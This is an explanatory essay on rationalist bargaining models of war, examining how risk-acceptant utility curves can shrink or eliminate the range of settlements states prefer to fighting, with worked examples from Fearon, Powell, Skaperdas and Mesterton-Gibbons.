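# Risk-acceptant preferences and the bargaining range in rationalist models of war

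## The bargaining model of war and what it means to like risk

The bargaining model of war, a theory in international relations, treats war and negotiation as two ways of settling a dispute over how to divide something, such as territory or influence over a neighbour. Fighting destroys lives and property, so an agreement that gave each side about what it could expect from the war would seem to leave both better off. The model's best-known result is that such an agreement always exists if the two states are rational and a few assumptions hold. One of those assumptions is that neither state likes risk. A state that likes risk would rather gamble on getting everything than take a middling share for certain.

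### Why fight over what a treaty could settle?

Wars are costly, yet they keep happening. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon sorts the usual explanations into three groups. Leaders may be irrational and neglect the costs. They may start wars because they get the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may weigh the costs and risks properly, on behalf of the whole state, and still fight. Fearon's article is about the last group, which he calls rationalist explanations, and it treats each state as a single decision-maker.

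Fearon thinks that neither expected gains nor the absence of a world government explains why two governments would choose a costly war of that kind over a deal. He accepts that governments fight these wars because they expect to gain more than they lose, and that no world government exists to stop them. But the expected gain explains only why fighting might be better than doing nothing, and the absence of a world government explains only why states are free to fight.

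Suppose two states fight for a year over a province and end with a border down the middle of it. Both would have done better to draw the same border a year earlier and keep the money and soldiers they lost. Economists call an outcome inefficient if another available outcome is better for everyone involved. In this sense, war is always inefficient after the fact (*ex post*), even if the costs were small or one side gained more than it spent. The one exception Fearon allows is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

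Both governments know before the war that it will cost them something, so we need to explain why they sometimes fail to agree beforehand (*ex ante*). In other cases they do agree. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal literature, gives the example of Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

Once a war is over, anyone can name a treaty that would have produced the same result with less destruction. But before it starts, governments don't know who would win, so each has to compare a certain deal with a gamble, and both must prefer the deal. Many scholars before Fearon assumed that rational states could reach a deadlock in which no deal meets that condition. To determine whether they can, we have to specify how a state values a gamble.

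### War as a costly lottery

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and a stake of size 1. If they agree on a division, A gets a share x, between 0 and 1, and B gets 1 − x. For example, x could be the proportion of a disputed territory that A controls.

Each state assigns a number, its utility, to every share it might receive, and a larger share always has a higher utility. For both states, receiving the whole stake has a utility of 1 and receiving none of it has a utility of 0. This scale loses no information because utility has no natural zero or unit, much as a thermometer can use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

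If the states fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole stake. Both also pay for the fighting. The model writes these costs as c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both greater than zero and both in units of utility. War is therefore a costly lottery, and its value to A is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c<sub>A</sub> = p − c<sub>A</sub>.

The same sum for B gives 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>.

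Because the whole stake is worth 1, c<sub>A</sub> is A's cost of war relative to what A could win. The same losses in lives and money therefore produce a higher c<sub>A</sub> when the prize is a barren island than when it is a capital city. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have large cost terms even if neither expects much damage.

Baliga and Sjöström's baseline model is nearly the same as this one, and they list its simplifications: two unitary actors, no misperception, no choice between spending on arms and other things, and a war that always produces a winner and ends the game.

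### A hundred dollars to divide

Fearon illustrates the model with two people and $100. If they can agree on a split, they keep what they agreed to. If they cannot, they can go to war, at a price of $20 each, and each then has an even chance of winning the whole $100. The war is worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

to each of them on average. If averages are all they care about, neither will accept less than $30, and both will prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. In whole dollars these splits run from $31 for one and $69 for the other to $69 and $31. The room for a deal comes entirely from the price of fighting. Two people who fight can expect $60 between them, while two people who agree have $100, and the $40 difference is what they stand to save.

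The general case works the same way. A party that cares only about averages is risk-neutral, and its utility for a share is simply the size of the share. State A then prefers a division to war if

x > p − c<sub>A</sub>,

and B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, which rearranges to

x < p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Every division between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> satisfies both conditions, and this interval is the bargaining range. A side's reservation share is the smallest share it would accept instead of war, which is p − c<sub>A</sub> for A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> for B. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and both costs are 0.2, so each side's reservation share is 0.3 and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

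The width of the range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, which does not depend on p. If A's probability of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range moves up to run from 0.5 to 0.9. B has to settle for less, but the range is as wide as before. When A is very likely to win, the upper end reaches 1 and the range stops there, since A cannot get more than everything. An unequal balance of power therefore cannot by itself explain a war between risk-neutral states. The range widens as the costs of war rise and narrows as they fall, but it does not close as long as fighting has any cost.

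### Liking and disliking risk

These sums rest on expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and that one should prefer the option with the highest total.

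The utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose a state is indifferent between getting half of a territory for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the whole and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. Its utility for half the territory is then 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility.

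A person who maximises expected utility is by construction neutral about risk in utility but, as Stefánsson stresses, can have any attitude to risk in money or land. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates this with a choice between $50 for certain and a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, which averages $50. A person who strictly prefers the certain $50 is risk-averse. The first $50 must then add more utility than the second, so a graph of utility against money is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening out. A person who prefers the toss is risk-acceptant. The second $50 then adds more utility than the first, so the graph is convex, getting steeper as it rises.

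One can put a figure on the attitude by asking what certain sum would be exactly as good as the coin toss. That sum is the toss's certainty equivalent. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for everybody, and the certainty equivalent is whatever sum has a utility of 0.5. Three simple curves give three different answers:

| Utility of a share x of the $100 | Utility of $50 | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Attitude to risk |
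|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.71 | $25 | risk-averse |
| x (straight line) | 0.50 | $50 | risk-neutral |
| x² (convex) | 0.25 | about $71 | risk-acceptant |

The person in the bottom row would turn down a certain $70 for an even chance of $100. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* includes a general proof that the certainty equivalent of a gamble is at or below its average payoff when utility is concave, equal to the average when utility is a straight line, and above it when utility is strictly convex. A reservation share is the certainty equivalent of war, the certain share that a state finds exactly as good as fighting.

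Calling someone risk-acceptant in this sense reveals less about their temperament than the phrase suggests. Buchak describes two people who both take the certain $50 over the coin toss. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending with nothing. Expected utility theory assigns both of them a concave utility curve, which Buchak counts against the theory. A convex curve is ambiguous in the same way. A traveller whose ticket costs $100 will toss the coin because $50 won't buy it, and a gambler may toss it for the thrill. In the model of war, then, a risk-acceptant state may have a gambler's temperament, or it may find half the prize close to useless. Neither kind of state has to enjoy fighting, and the cost of war stays positive for both.

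The curve can also be concave over some levels of wealth and convex over others. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a curve in 1948 to try to explain why people both insure their houses and play roulette. The shape also depends on the units on the horizontal axis. Fearon points out that a state's risk attitude is always an attitude towards gambles in some particular quantity, so its practical effect depends on what the two sides are bargaining over.

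### What the guarantee assumes

For Fearon's result to cover more than the risk-neutral case, he needs three substantive assumptions:

- There is a true probability p that A would win, and both states know that there is.
- Both states are risk-averse or risk-neutral over the stake.
- The stake is perfectly divisible, so that every share between 0 and 1 is a possible settlement.

The assumption about p is weaker than it may look. If both players in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. But rational players know they cannot both be right, so they know that some split is better for both than the war they would actually get, even if they disagree about which split that is.

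Divisibility seems to fail when states dispute which prince will sit on a throne. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, since states can add money or concessions on other issues to make up the difference. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that supposedly indivisible stakes should count as commitment problems, one of the two mechanisms to which Fearon gives most weight.

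Those two mechanisms explain how rational states can fail to reach a bargain even when one exists. Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that the other side does not. Because states have reason to misrepresent this information, talking may not reveal which deals the other side would accept. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

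A liking for risk raises a more basic problem, because it affects whether there is any bargain that both sides prefer to war. Fearon discusses the possibility in a few sentences, comparing a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler and doubting that many have existed. Yet his proof assumes that leaders are not risk-acceptant. Baliga and Sjöström rely on this assumption too, using concave utility to argue that a share p of the stake must be better than a costly war that wins all of it with probability p.

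A state with the convex utility curve in the bottom row of the table values half the stake for certain at 0.25. If war gives it even odds of winning the whole stake and costs 0.2 in utility, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the state rejects an even split and fights. The war is still inefficient after the fact, because whether the state wins or loses, it would have preferred the same outcome without the cost of fighting. But before the war, it prefers a costly chance at the whole stake to half of it for certain. Whether some other split could satisfy both sides depends on how sharply each side's utility curves and how much the fighting costs.

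## When a settlement both sides prefer exists, and when it does not

The state with the utility curve x² that refuses an even split may still accept a larger share. War is worth 0.3 to it, so the smallest share it will accept is √0.3, or about 0.55. Suppose its opponent is risk-neutral, has the same even chance of winning and also loses 0.2 in utility by fighting. The opponent will accept 0.3 of the stake, so any division that gives the first state between 0.55 and 0.70 is acceptable to both. If the opponent also has the curve x², it too needs at least 0.55. Together they then need about 1.10 of a stake of size 1, so no division is acceptable to both.

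Fearon's guarantee does not apply to either pair, because each includes a risk-acceptant state. Only one step of his proof relies on the assumption that neither state likes risk.

### The step that needs concavity

In Claim 1 of his appendix, Fearon proves that there are divisions which both states prefer to war. With u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> for the two utility curves, the proof goes like this:

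1. Choose a number ε that is greater than zero but smaller than both c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>.
2. Mark off the band of divisions from p − ε to p + ε. If the band runs past 0 or 1, cut it off there.
3. Take any division x in the band. Because A's utility is concave, u<sub>A</sub>(x) ≥ x.
4. Since x is at least p − ε, and ε is smaller than c<sub>A</sub>, x is greater than p − c<sub>A</sub>. So u<sub>A</sub>(x) > p − c<sub>A</sub>, and A prefers the division to war.

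The same steps with 1 − x in place of x show that B prefers it too. Fearon only needs a narrow band around p to show that the bargaining range isn't empty.

Every step except step 3 is arithmetic. A's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole stake, so A's utility curve runs from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right. The straight line between those corners has height x at every point x. A concave curve between the same corners never falls below that line, so u<sub>A</sub>(x) ≥ x. This means that A likes a certain share x at least as much as a chance x of getting everything and otherwise nothing.

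If p = 0.4 and each side's cost of fighting is 0.2, war is worth 0.2 to A and 0.4 to B. Suppose a settlement gives A 0.4 of the stake and B the remaining 0.6. With concave utility, A values its share at 0.4 or more and B values its share at 0.6 or more, so both prefer the settlement to war by at least 0.2. With the convex utility function x², A values its share at only 0.16 and B at only 0.36, so both would rather fight than accept this split.

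But a convex curve doesn't always have this effect. With the curve x<sup>1.5</sup>, A's share is worth about 0.25 and B's about 0.46. These values are 0.15 and 0.14 below the straight line, so step 3 fails, but both are still above the value of war because a war would cost each state 0.2. Concavity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a settlement. Dividing the stake in proportion to the odds will satisfy both states as long as each state's curve, at its own share, falls below the line by less than its cost of war.

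Fearon also notes that if both states are risk-averse, they prefer some agreements to war even when fighting has no costs. A strictly concave utility function lies above the straight line between its endpoints, so each state prefers a guaranteed share equal to its probability of winning to the gamble of war.

Fearon loosely paraphrases his assumption as a preference for half of whatever is at issue over an even chance of all or nothing. This paraphrase covers only the point on the utility curve where the chance of winning is one half. If A's chance of winning is 0.9, step 3 of the proof applies to A's curve near 0.9 and to B's curve near 0.1. A weak state could prefer half the stake to an even chance of the whole, but prefer a one-in-ten chance of the whole to a certain tenth. The proof would then fail, even though the paraphrase is true of both states.

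### Adding up the reservation shares

To find out whether a range exists for any pair of curves, we can ask each state for its reservation share and see whether the stake is large enough to cover both. A's reservation share, r<sub>A</sub>, is the share whose utility equals the value of war:

u<sub>A</sub>(r<sub>A</sub>) = p − c<sub>A</sub>, and likewise u<sub>B</sub>(r<sub>B</sub>) = 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>.

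State A accepts any division x that is at least r<sub>A</sub>. State B has to keep at least r<sub>B</sub>, so it accepts any x up to 1 − r<sub>B</sub>. Some x satisfies both of them if and only if r<sub>A</sub> ≤ 1 − r<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as

r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1.

If the two states' reservation shares sum to less than 1, the bargaining range is as wide as the difference between that sum and 1. If they sum to exactly 1, only one division remains, and it leaves both states indifferent between peace and war. If war is so costly that its value to a state is negative, that state's reservation share is 0, because it would rather get nothing than fight.

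The test assumes only that the curves rise continuously. Concavity matters because it keeps r<sub>A</sub> at or below p − c<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> at or below 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so the reservation shares sum to at most 1 − c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>, which is less than 1.

There is a shortcut when the odds are even and the two states have the same curve and the same cost c. Their reservation shares are then equal, so the range exists if neither asks for more than half:

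u(½) ≥ ½ − c.

To tell whether two evenly matched states of this kind both prefer some settlement to war, we would only need to know how much each values half the stake and what each expects to lose by fighting, not the rest of their utility curves.

### The utility frontier

A graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis also shows the result. Each division of the stake is a point. If B gets everything, the point is in the top left corner, at (0, 1), and if A gets everything, it is in the bottom right corner, at (1, 0). The divisions in between form a curve, called the utility frontier, that joins these two points.

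Two risk-neutral states have a straight utility frontier, because whatever utility one gains, the other loses. With two risk-averse states the frontier bulges outwards, since an even split gives each a utility above 0.5. With two risk-acceptant states it curves inwards. If both have the utility function x², an even split gives each a utility of only 0.25.

War is a single point on this graph, at (p − c<sub>A</sub>, 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>). If fighting cost nothing, the point would lie on the straight line between the corners. The costs move it left and down. Both states prefer any settlement on the frontier that is above and to the right of the war point. Such settlements exist when the war point lies inside the frontier. If it lies beyond the frontier, every division gives at least one state less than it expects from war.

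Suppose two states each value a share x of the stake at x² and have even odds of winning a war. An even split gives each state a utility of 0.25, so the frontier of peaceful divisions passes through (0.25, 0.25). With war costs of 0.2 for each state, the war point is (0.3, 0.3), which is outside the frontier, so no division is better than war for both. With costs of 0.3, the war point is (0.2, 0.2), which is inside the frontier, and both states prefer an even split to war. The straight line between the frontier's corners represents lotteries that award the whole stake to one state. Powell (2006) allows these lotteries in *War as a Commitment Problem* and can therefore claim that a range exists even between risk-acceptant states. The range as defined here includes only divisions made without a lottery.

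Stergios Skaperdas's *Bargaining versus Fighting* (2006) uses the same picture but adds an earlier stage, in which both sides choose how much to spend on arms before deciding whether to bargain or fight. If A buys more arms, the war point moves in A's favour. The frontier moves too, because resources that go into arms can't produce anything else. Both sides have already spent this money when they bargain and can't recover it by making peace, so even an enormous military budget doesn't by itself create a settlement that both prefer to war. Only the additional costs of fighting (ammunition, destruction, deaths and injuries) separate the war point from the straight line.

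### How much convexity it takes

Theorists often model a state's utility as u(x) = x<sup>ρ</sup>, where the risk exponent ρ is below 1 for a risk-averse state, 1 for a risk-neutral one and above 1 for a risk-acceptant one. A state's reservation share is then the value of war raised to the power 1/ρ. The mathematician Mike Mesterton-Gibbons plots four cases in his lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*. In each, A wins with probability 2/5, each state's cost of war is 1/5, and both states have the same exponent.

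| Risk exponent of both states | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.04 to 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | none |

The bargaining range shrinks from both ends as the exponent rises. It loses more than two thirds of its width between 1 and 1.5, and closes at about 1.77. Two mildly risk-acceptant states can still find a deal, but they have much less room for error than two risk-neutral ones.

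With even odds we can use the shortcut. If both states pay 0.2, war is worth 0.3 to each, and the range survives as long as half the stake is worth at least 0.3. Since half the stake is worth 0.5<sup>ρ</sup>, the range closes when ρ passes

ln 0.3 / ln 0.5 ≈ 1.74.

An exponent of 1.74 doesn't mean much by itself, but the choice behind it does. A state at this threshold would be willing to exchange half of the stake, for certain, for a 30 per cent chance of the whole and a 70 per cent chance of nothing. Cheaper wars have a lower threshold:

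| Cost of war to each state, at even odds | Exponent at which the range closes | Chance of the whole that is as good as a certain half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 1.74 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 2.32 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 3.32 | 10% |

In the bottom rows, a settlement exists unless both states would make the peculiar choice to give up a certain half of the stake for one chance in five or ten of getting all of it. But when war costs each side 1 per cent of the stake's value, almost any shared liking for risk rules out a settlement. Because the costs are relative to the stake, the top rows could describe a skirmish or a terrible war over something that both governments consider vastly more important than the war's costs.

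The thresholds for ρ depend on the family of curves, and x<sup>ρ</sup> is only the most convenient one. The curve 1 − (1 − x)<sup>1/ρ</sup> also rises from 0 to 1 and is convex when ρ is above 1. At even odds and costs of 0.2, two states with this curve have no settlement they both prefer to war once ρ reaches 1.94, compared with 1.74 for x<sup>ρ</sup>. The last column of the table stays the same because it refers to what half the stake is worth, whatever the formula.

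The choice of curve can reverse a model's prediction as well as move a threshold. In another lecture, *War and Power*, Mesterton-Gibbons works through a model of how long a declining power chooses to resist a rising one. With one family of curves, greater risk acceptance prolongs resistance until ρ reaches about 1.41, and with another only until ρ reaches about 0.71. Between those values, a range that includes risk neutrality, the two families give opposite answers. He sees no decisive reason to prefer either family. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate ρ from one kind of choice a state makes and then rely on the formula to predict its behaviour in another.

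Skaperdas shows that production can also make a state's curve convex. If land has diminishing returns, two states that each hold part of a valley produce more than they could expect from gambling on the whole of it, but with increasing returns they produce less. He suggests irrigation and transport as examples of increasing returns, since a plain under a single state can have one network instead of two incompatible ones. Indivisibility is the limiting case, because the value of any share short of the whole approaches zero as the exponent ρ grows. When ρ is 10, half the stake is worth about 0.001, and a state that values war at 0.3 needs 89 per cent of the stake to stay at peace.

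### When only one side likes risk

Suppose A values a share x of the stake at x², B is risk-neutral, each has an even chance of winning, and war costs each of them 0.1. The expected utility of war is then 0.4 for both. A will accept no share smaller than √0.4, or about 0.63, while B needs at least 0.40 and so will concede no more than 0.60. A's minimum exceeds B's maximum offer by about 3 per cent of the stake, so the bargaining range is empty even though only A is risk-acceptant.

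Raising each state's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.12 would be enough to restore the bargaining range, because A would then accept as little as 0.616 of the stake and B would concede up to 0.62. The range would also return if B were risk-averse. With an exponent of 0.5 and the original costs, B would still value war at 0.4 but would accept as little as 0.16 of the stake (0.4²) to avoid it, so the range would run from 0.63 to 0.84.

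In this last case, there are settlements that both sides prefer to war, but they may not seem fair. B's army is as good as A's, yet B can keep at most 37 per cent of the stake. The range excludes even an equal split, which would seem the natural settlement between equals. If an outsider proposed one because it reflects the balance of power, A would fight rather than accept it.

Skaperdas concludes that one risk-acceptant side is not sufficient for war, because the other may be risk-averse enough to compensate, but that two risk-acceptant sides are. The claim about two sides holds in his comparison, which includes no costs of fighting beyond the arms both sides have already bought. Each side then requires a share larger than its probability of winning, and since those probabilities add up to 1, the reservation shares add up to more than 1. Once fighting has a further cost, two risk-acceptant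 states may well have a bargaining range, as they do in Mesterton-Gibbons's case with an exponent of 1.5.

### Wars that destroy the prize

In Fearon's model, war reduces each side's utility by a fixed amount, whether it wins or loses. This is a reasonable way to model soldiers' deaths. It fits less well when armies fight over a province and wreck its factories, because the damage shrinks the winner's prize but takes nothing more from the loser, who would have had none of the province anyway. Powell models this kind of damage by assuming that war destroys a fraction d of the territory and the winner gets the rest.

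For risk-neutral states the two versions are much alike. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, and the bargaining range has width d. Skaperdas also considers a third version, in which war's losses fall only on the losing side, and says that the choice of version doesn't change the finding that both sides prefer to settle. The choice does matter for states that like risk.

With the curve x<sup>ρ</sup>, the winner's prize has a utility of (1 − d)<sup>ρ</sup>, so war is worth p(1 − d)<sup>ρ</sup> to A. Taking this to the power 1/ρ gives a reservation share of (1 − d)p<sup>1/ρ</sup>. B's is (1 − d)(1 − p)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, and the test becomes

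(1 − d)(p<sup>1/ρ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>1/ρ</sup>) ≤ 1.

From this we can work out how destructive a war must be for there to be a settlement that two equally risk-acceptant states would both accept. At even odds and an exponent of 2, the second bracket is √0.5 + √0.5, or 1.41. War must then destroy at least 1 − 1/1.41, or 29 per cent, of the stake.

A risk-neutral state values a war at even odds at 0.4 if the war destroys 20 per cent of the stake, or if it destroys nothing but costs each side 0.1 in utility. Two states with an exponent of 1.4 value half the stake at 0.379. They value the war with the fixed cost at 0.4, so no division of the stake is acceptable to both. They value the destructive war at only 0.366, so they would divide the stake peacefully. Destruction lowers their value for war more because a convex utility curve is steepest near the top, which makes the last part of the prize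 the most valuable. For these two wars, the bargaining range closes at an exponent of 1.32 with the fixed cost and 1.47 with the destruction.

If war destroys half of the stake or more, a settlement exists whatever the shape of the two states' utility curves. When a share d is destroyed, the most a state can win is 1 − d, so neither would ask for more than that to stay out of the war. If d is at least one half, their demands add up to no more than the whole stake, and each can have in peace what it would have got by winning. A fixed cost doesn't guarantee a settlement in this way, since with a cost of 0.2 and even odds, a high enough exponent will always close the range.

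Whether a dispute has a settlement that both sides prefer to war can therefore depend on how the analyst models the costs. Casualties and spending that leave the prize intact do little to restrain a risk-acceptant state if it values the prize highly enough. Damage to the prize restrains such a state more than it would a risk-neutral one.

### Parity and preponderance

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) describes a long-running debate among political scientists over whether peace is more secure when two states are equally strong or when one is much stronger. According to the balance-of-power school, equality restrains both sides' demands. The preponderance-of-power school replies that the stronger side doesn't need to fight to get what it wants and the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

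If both states are risk-neutral or risk-averse and know everything about each other, there are settlements both prefer to war at every balance of power, and bargaining never ends in war. In Powell's model, the balance of power starts to affect the chance of war when the states are unsure of each other's willingness to fight. The chance of war then depends on how far the existing division of benefits differs from the one the balance of power would produce, so an unequal division can carry little risk of war if the states' power is similarly unequal.

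When states are risk-acceptant, the balance of power affects whether a settlement both prefer to war exists, even under complete information. The following table shows the share of the stake that war must destroy for such a settlement to exist between two states with the same exponent.

| Exponent of both states | A wins with probability 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% | 19% | 13% | 4% |
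| 2 | 29% | 28% | 21% | 9% |
| 3 | 37% | 36% | 30% | 17% |

In every row, even odds of winning leave the least room for a deal. For example, if both states have an exponent of 2 and war would destroy a quarter of the stake, a settlement both prefer exists when A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but not when the odds are even.

Risk-acceptant states demand a larger share of the stake than their chance of winning, and their combined excess is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. With a utility exponent of 2, and ignoring the destruction war causes, each state demands 0.71 of the stake at even odds, which is 0.21 more than its chance of winning. When A's chance is 0.9, it demands 0.95, only 0.05 more, because a nearly certain war offers little to gamble on. B demands 0.32, which is 0.22 more than its chance. The excess demands add up to 0.41 at even odds and 0.26 when A's chance is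 0.9.

Fixed costs in utility produce the same pattern. If two states with an exponent of 2 each lose 0.2 in utility by fighting, the range is empty when A's chance of winning is between about 0.28 and 0.72, but not outside that interval. For two risk-averse states, by contrast, the range is widest at even odds. With an exponent of 0.5 and no costs, the range is 0.5 wide at even odds and 0.18 wide when A's chance is 0.9.

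The pattern holds for any two states with the same costs and the same convex curve, not just x<sup>ρ</sup>, provided the curve is convex all the way from 0 to 1. It need not hold if the curve is convex in some places and concave in others, as it may be for a leader who has to keep the loyalty of supporters. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) examines that case.

It also does not hold if the states differ in their taste for risk. Suppose A has an exponent of 2 and B is risk-neutral. War must destroy 17 per cent of the stake to make a deal possible at even odds, and 5 per cent if A has a 90 per cent chance of winning. The figure is highest, at 20 per cent, when A has a 25 per cent chance, so the most dangerous balance for this pair is one in which the risk-acceptant state is the weaker one. A is unlikely to win a war, but it values that chance more than a certain share of the stake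 equal to its probability of winning.

So the preponderance school is right about two equally risk-acceptant states, though not for the reason it gives. The historical record can't easily confirm this. Powell's review lists statistical studies that found peace more likely at parity, others that found it more likely under preponderance, and one by Singer, Bremer and Stuckey that found it more likely at parity in the nineteenth century and under preponderance in the twentieth. If parity is dangerous only for certain pairs of states, data that pool all kinds of states may well show no consistent pattern.

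### Why better information doesn't help

Even when a bargaining range exists, rational states can go to war because one of them doesn't know where the range ends. Mesterton-Gibbons analyses a risk-neutral state A that makes a single demand without knowing B's cost of war, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B is certain to accept a modest demand, but a larger one gains A more if B accepts it and risks war if B doesn't. If A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 and its cost of war is 0.2, its best demand is 0.8 of the stake, and B fights 40 per cent of the time.

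A's attitude to risk affects this calculation even when there is no danger of the range closing. With an exponent of 0.5 and everything else the same, A demands 0.57 and the chance of war falls to 17 per cent. With an exponent of 1.5, it demands 0.92 and the chance rises to 52 per cent. In all three cases a range exists whatever B's cost turns out to be. Tarar (2022) finds more generally that, in bargaining under incomplete information, even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely, whether that side is risk-averse or risk-acceptant overall. This is because making an offer that the other side may reject is a lottery, in addition to the lottery of war.

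In the example, if A knew B's cost, it could avoid war altogether by demanding the most B would concede, and B would agree. Powell explains why such an agreement is always worthwhile for risk-neutral states. If B offers A its reservation share, A is as well off as it would be after a war. B keeps all of what fighting would have destroyed, so it does better than by fighting, however much it has to concede.

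This reasoning no longer holds when the reservation shares add up to more than 1. In the earlier example, state A has an exponent of 2 and faces a risk-neutral B at even odds, with costs of 0.1. B knows that A will accept a settlement of at least 0.63 of the stake. But if B concedes that much, it keeps 0.37, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from war. A knows that B would concede at most 0.60, which is worth 0.36 to A, while war is worth 0.4. Both states understand the situation fully, and neither is bluffing. Neither has to worry that the other will later break an agreement, because no agreement exists that both prefer to war.

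If the bargaining range is empty, then for every possible division of the stake, including the existing one, at least one state prefers war, and one state is enough to start it. In his 1996 article, Powell proves that two risk-neutral or risk-averse states can never both prefer war to the same status quo. If A has a share q and prefers war, then p − c<sub>A</sub> > u<sub>A</sub>(q) ≥ q, where the second inequality follows from concavity. If B also prefers war, then 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> > 1 − q for the same reason. Adding the two results gives 1 − c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub> > 1, which is impossible when war has a cost. Like Fearon's proof, this one uses concavity to show that a share is worth at least its size, and without concavity the conclusion can fail. For example, if two states have utility functions with an exponent of 2 and each holds half the stake, each values its half at 0.25.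 At even odds and with costs of 0.2 each, war is worth 0.3 to each state, so both prefer it.

More information can then make war more likely. Powell sees this in the years before 1939. Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more certain of his aims and concluded that it was not willing to satisfy them. Powell attributes wars of this kind to commitment problems, and the episode alone can't show whether Hitler's taste for risk had emptied the bargaining range. But two governments with an empty range could go through the same stages. They might negotiate while each hoped the other would settle for less, and they would fight once they learned each other's true reservation shares.

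## Whether a lottery could replace the war

When no division of the stake satisfies both states, war attracts them because it offers a chance of getting everything. A lottery could give them the same chance. If each would win a war half the time, they could toss a coin for the whole stake and lose no soldiers or money. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell argues that both would prefer this to fighting, whatever their attitudes to risk.

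### The same odds without the fighting

A costless lottery awards the stake at random with the same odds as war. State A gets everything with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the lottery's value to A is

p × u<sub>A</sub>(1) + (1 − p) × u<sub>A</sub>(0) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and the lottery is worth p, so A gains c<sub>A</sub> by choosing the lottery. B likewise gains c<sub>B</sub>. The shape of the utility curves makes no difference, because every curve has a value of 0 at nothing and 1 at the whole stake. Concave and convex curves differ only over partial shares, which the lottery never awards.

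Suppose two states both have a risk exponent of 2, even odds of winning, and a cost of war of 0.1 in utility:

| Outcome | Utility to each state |
|---|---|
| An even split for certain | 0.25 |
| War | 0.40 |
| A coin toss for the whole stake | 0.50 |

Each state would need at least √0.4, or about 0.63, of the stake to give up the war. No division can give both states that much, so the bargaining range is empty. Yet both would rather toss a coin for the whole stake than fight.

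The coin doesn't have to be fair. If a lottery gives A the whole stake with probability q, A prefers it to war when q is above p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it when q is below p + c<sub>B</sub>. In the example, both states prefer the lottery when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. These limits are the same as those of the bargaining range for two risk-neutral states, except that q is a probability of getting the whole stake rather than a share of it. Convex utility can therefore remove every certain division that both states prefer to war without changing the range of lotteries they both prefer to it.

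If war also damages the prize, a risk-acceptant state gains more than a risk-neutral one from replacing the war with a lottery. Suppose two states have even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize and have no other cost. A risk-neutral state values the war at 0.4 and a coin toss for the whole prize at 0.5, so it gains 0.1 from the coin toss. A state with a utility exponent of 2 also values the coin toss at 0.5, but it values the remaining four fifths of the prize at 0.64 and the war at 0.32, so it gains 0.18.

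Powell's argument also covers real wars, which can end in more than two ways. If a war had a 40 per cent chance of total victory for each side and a 20 per cent chance of ending with a border down the middle, the states could instead hold a lottery with the same three outcomes and probabilities, and avoid the destruction of fighting. Powell first developed the argument for stakes that cannot be divided, and he thanks Fearon for pointing out, in private correspondence, that it extends to risk-acceptant states.

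### The parallel with indivisible stakes

Powell imagines a territory that only one state can control. A war that destroys a fraction d of its value is again worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If they instead agree to award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, A expects p and B expects 1 − p, which is better for both. He then generalises the argument to any process of haggling and fighting. If both states know the probability that the process ends in A's favour, and the process destroys something, they would both prefer a lottery with that probability and no destruction.

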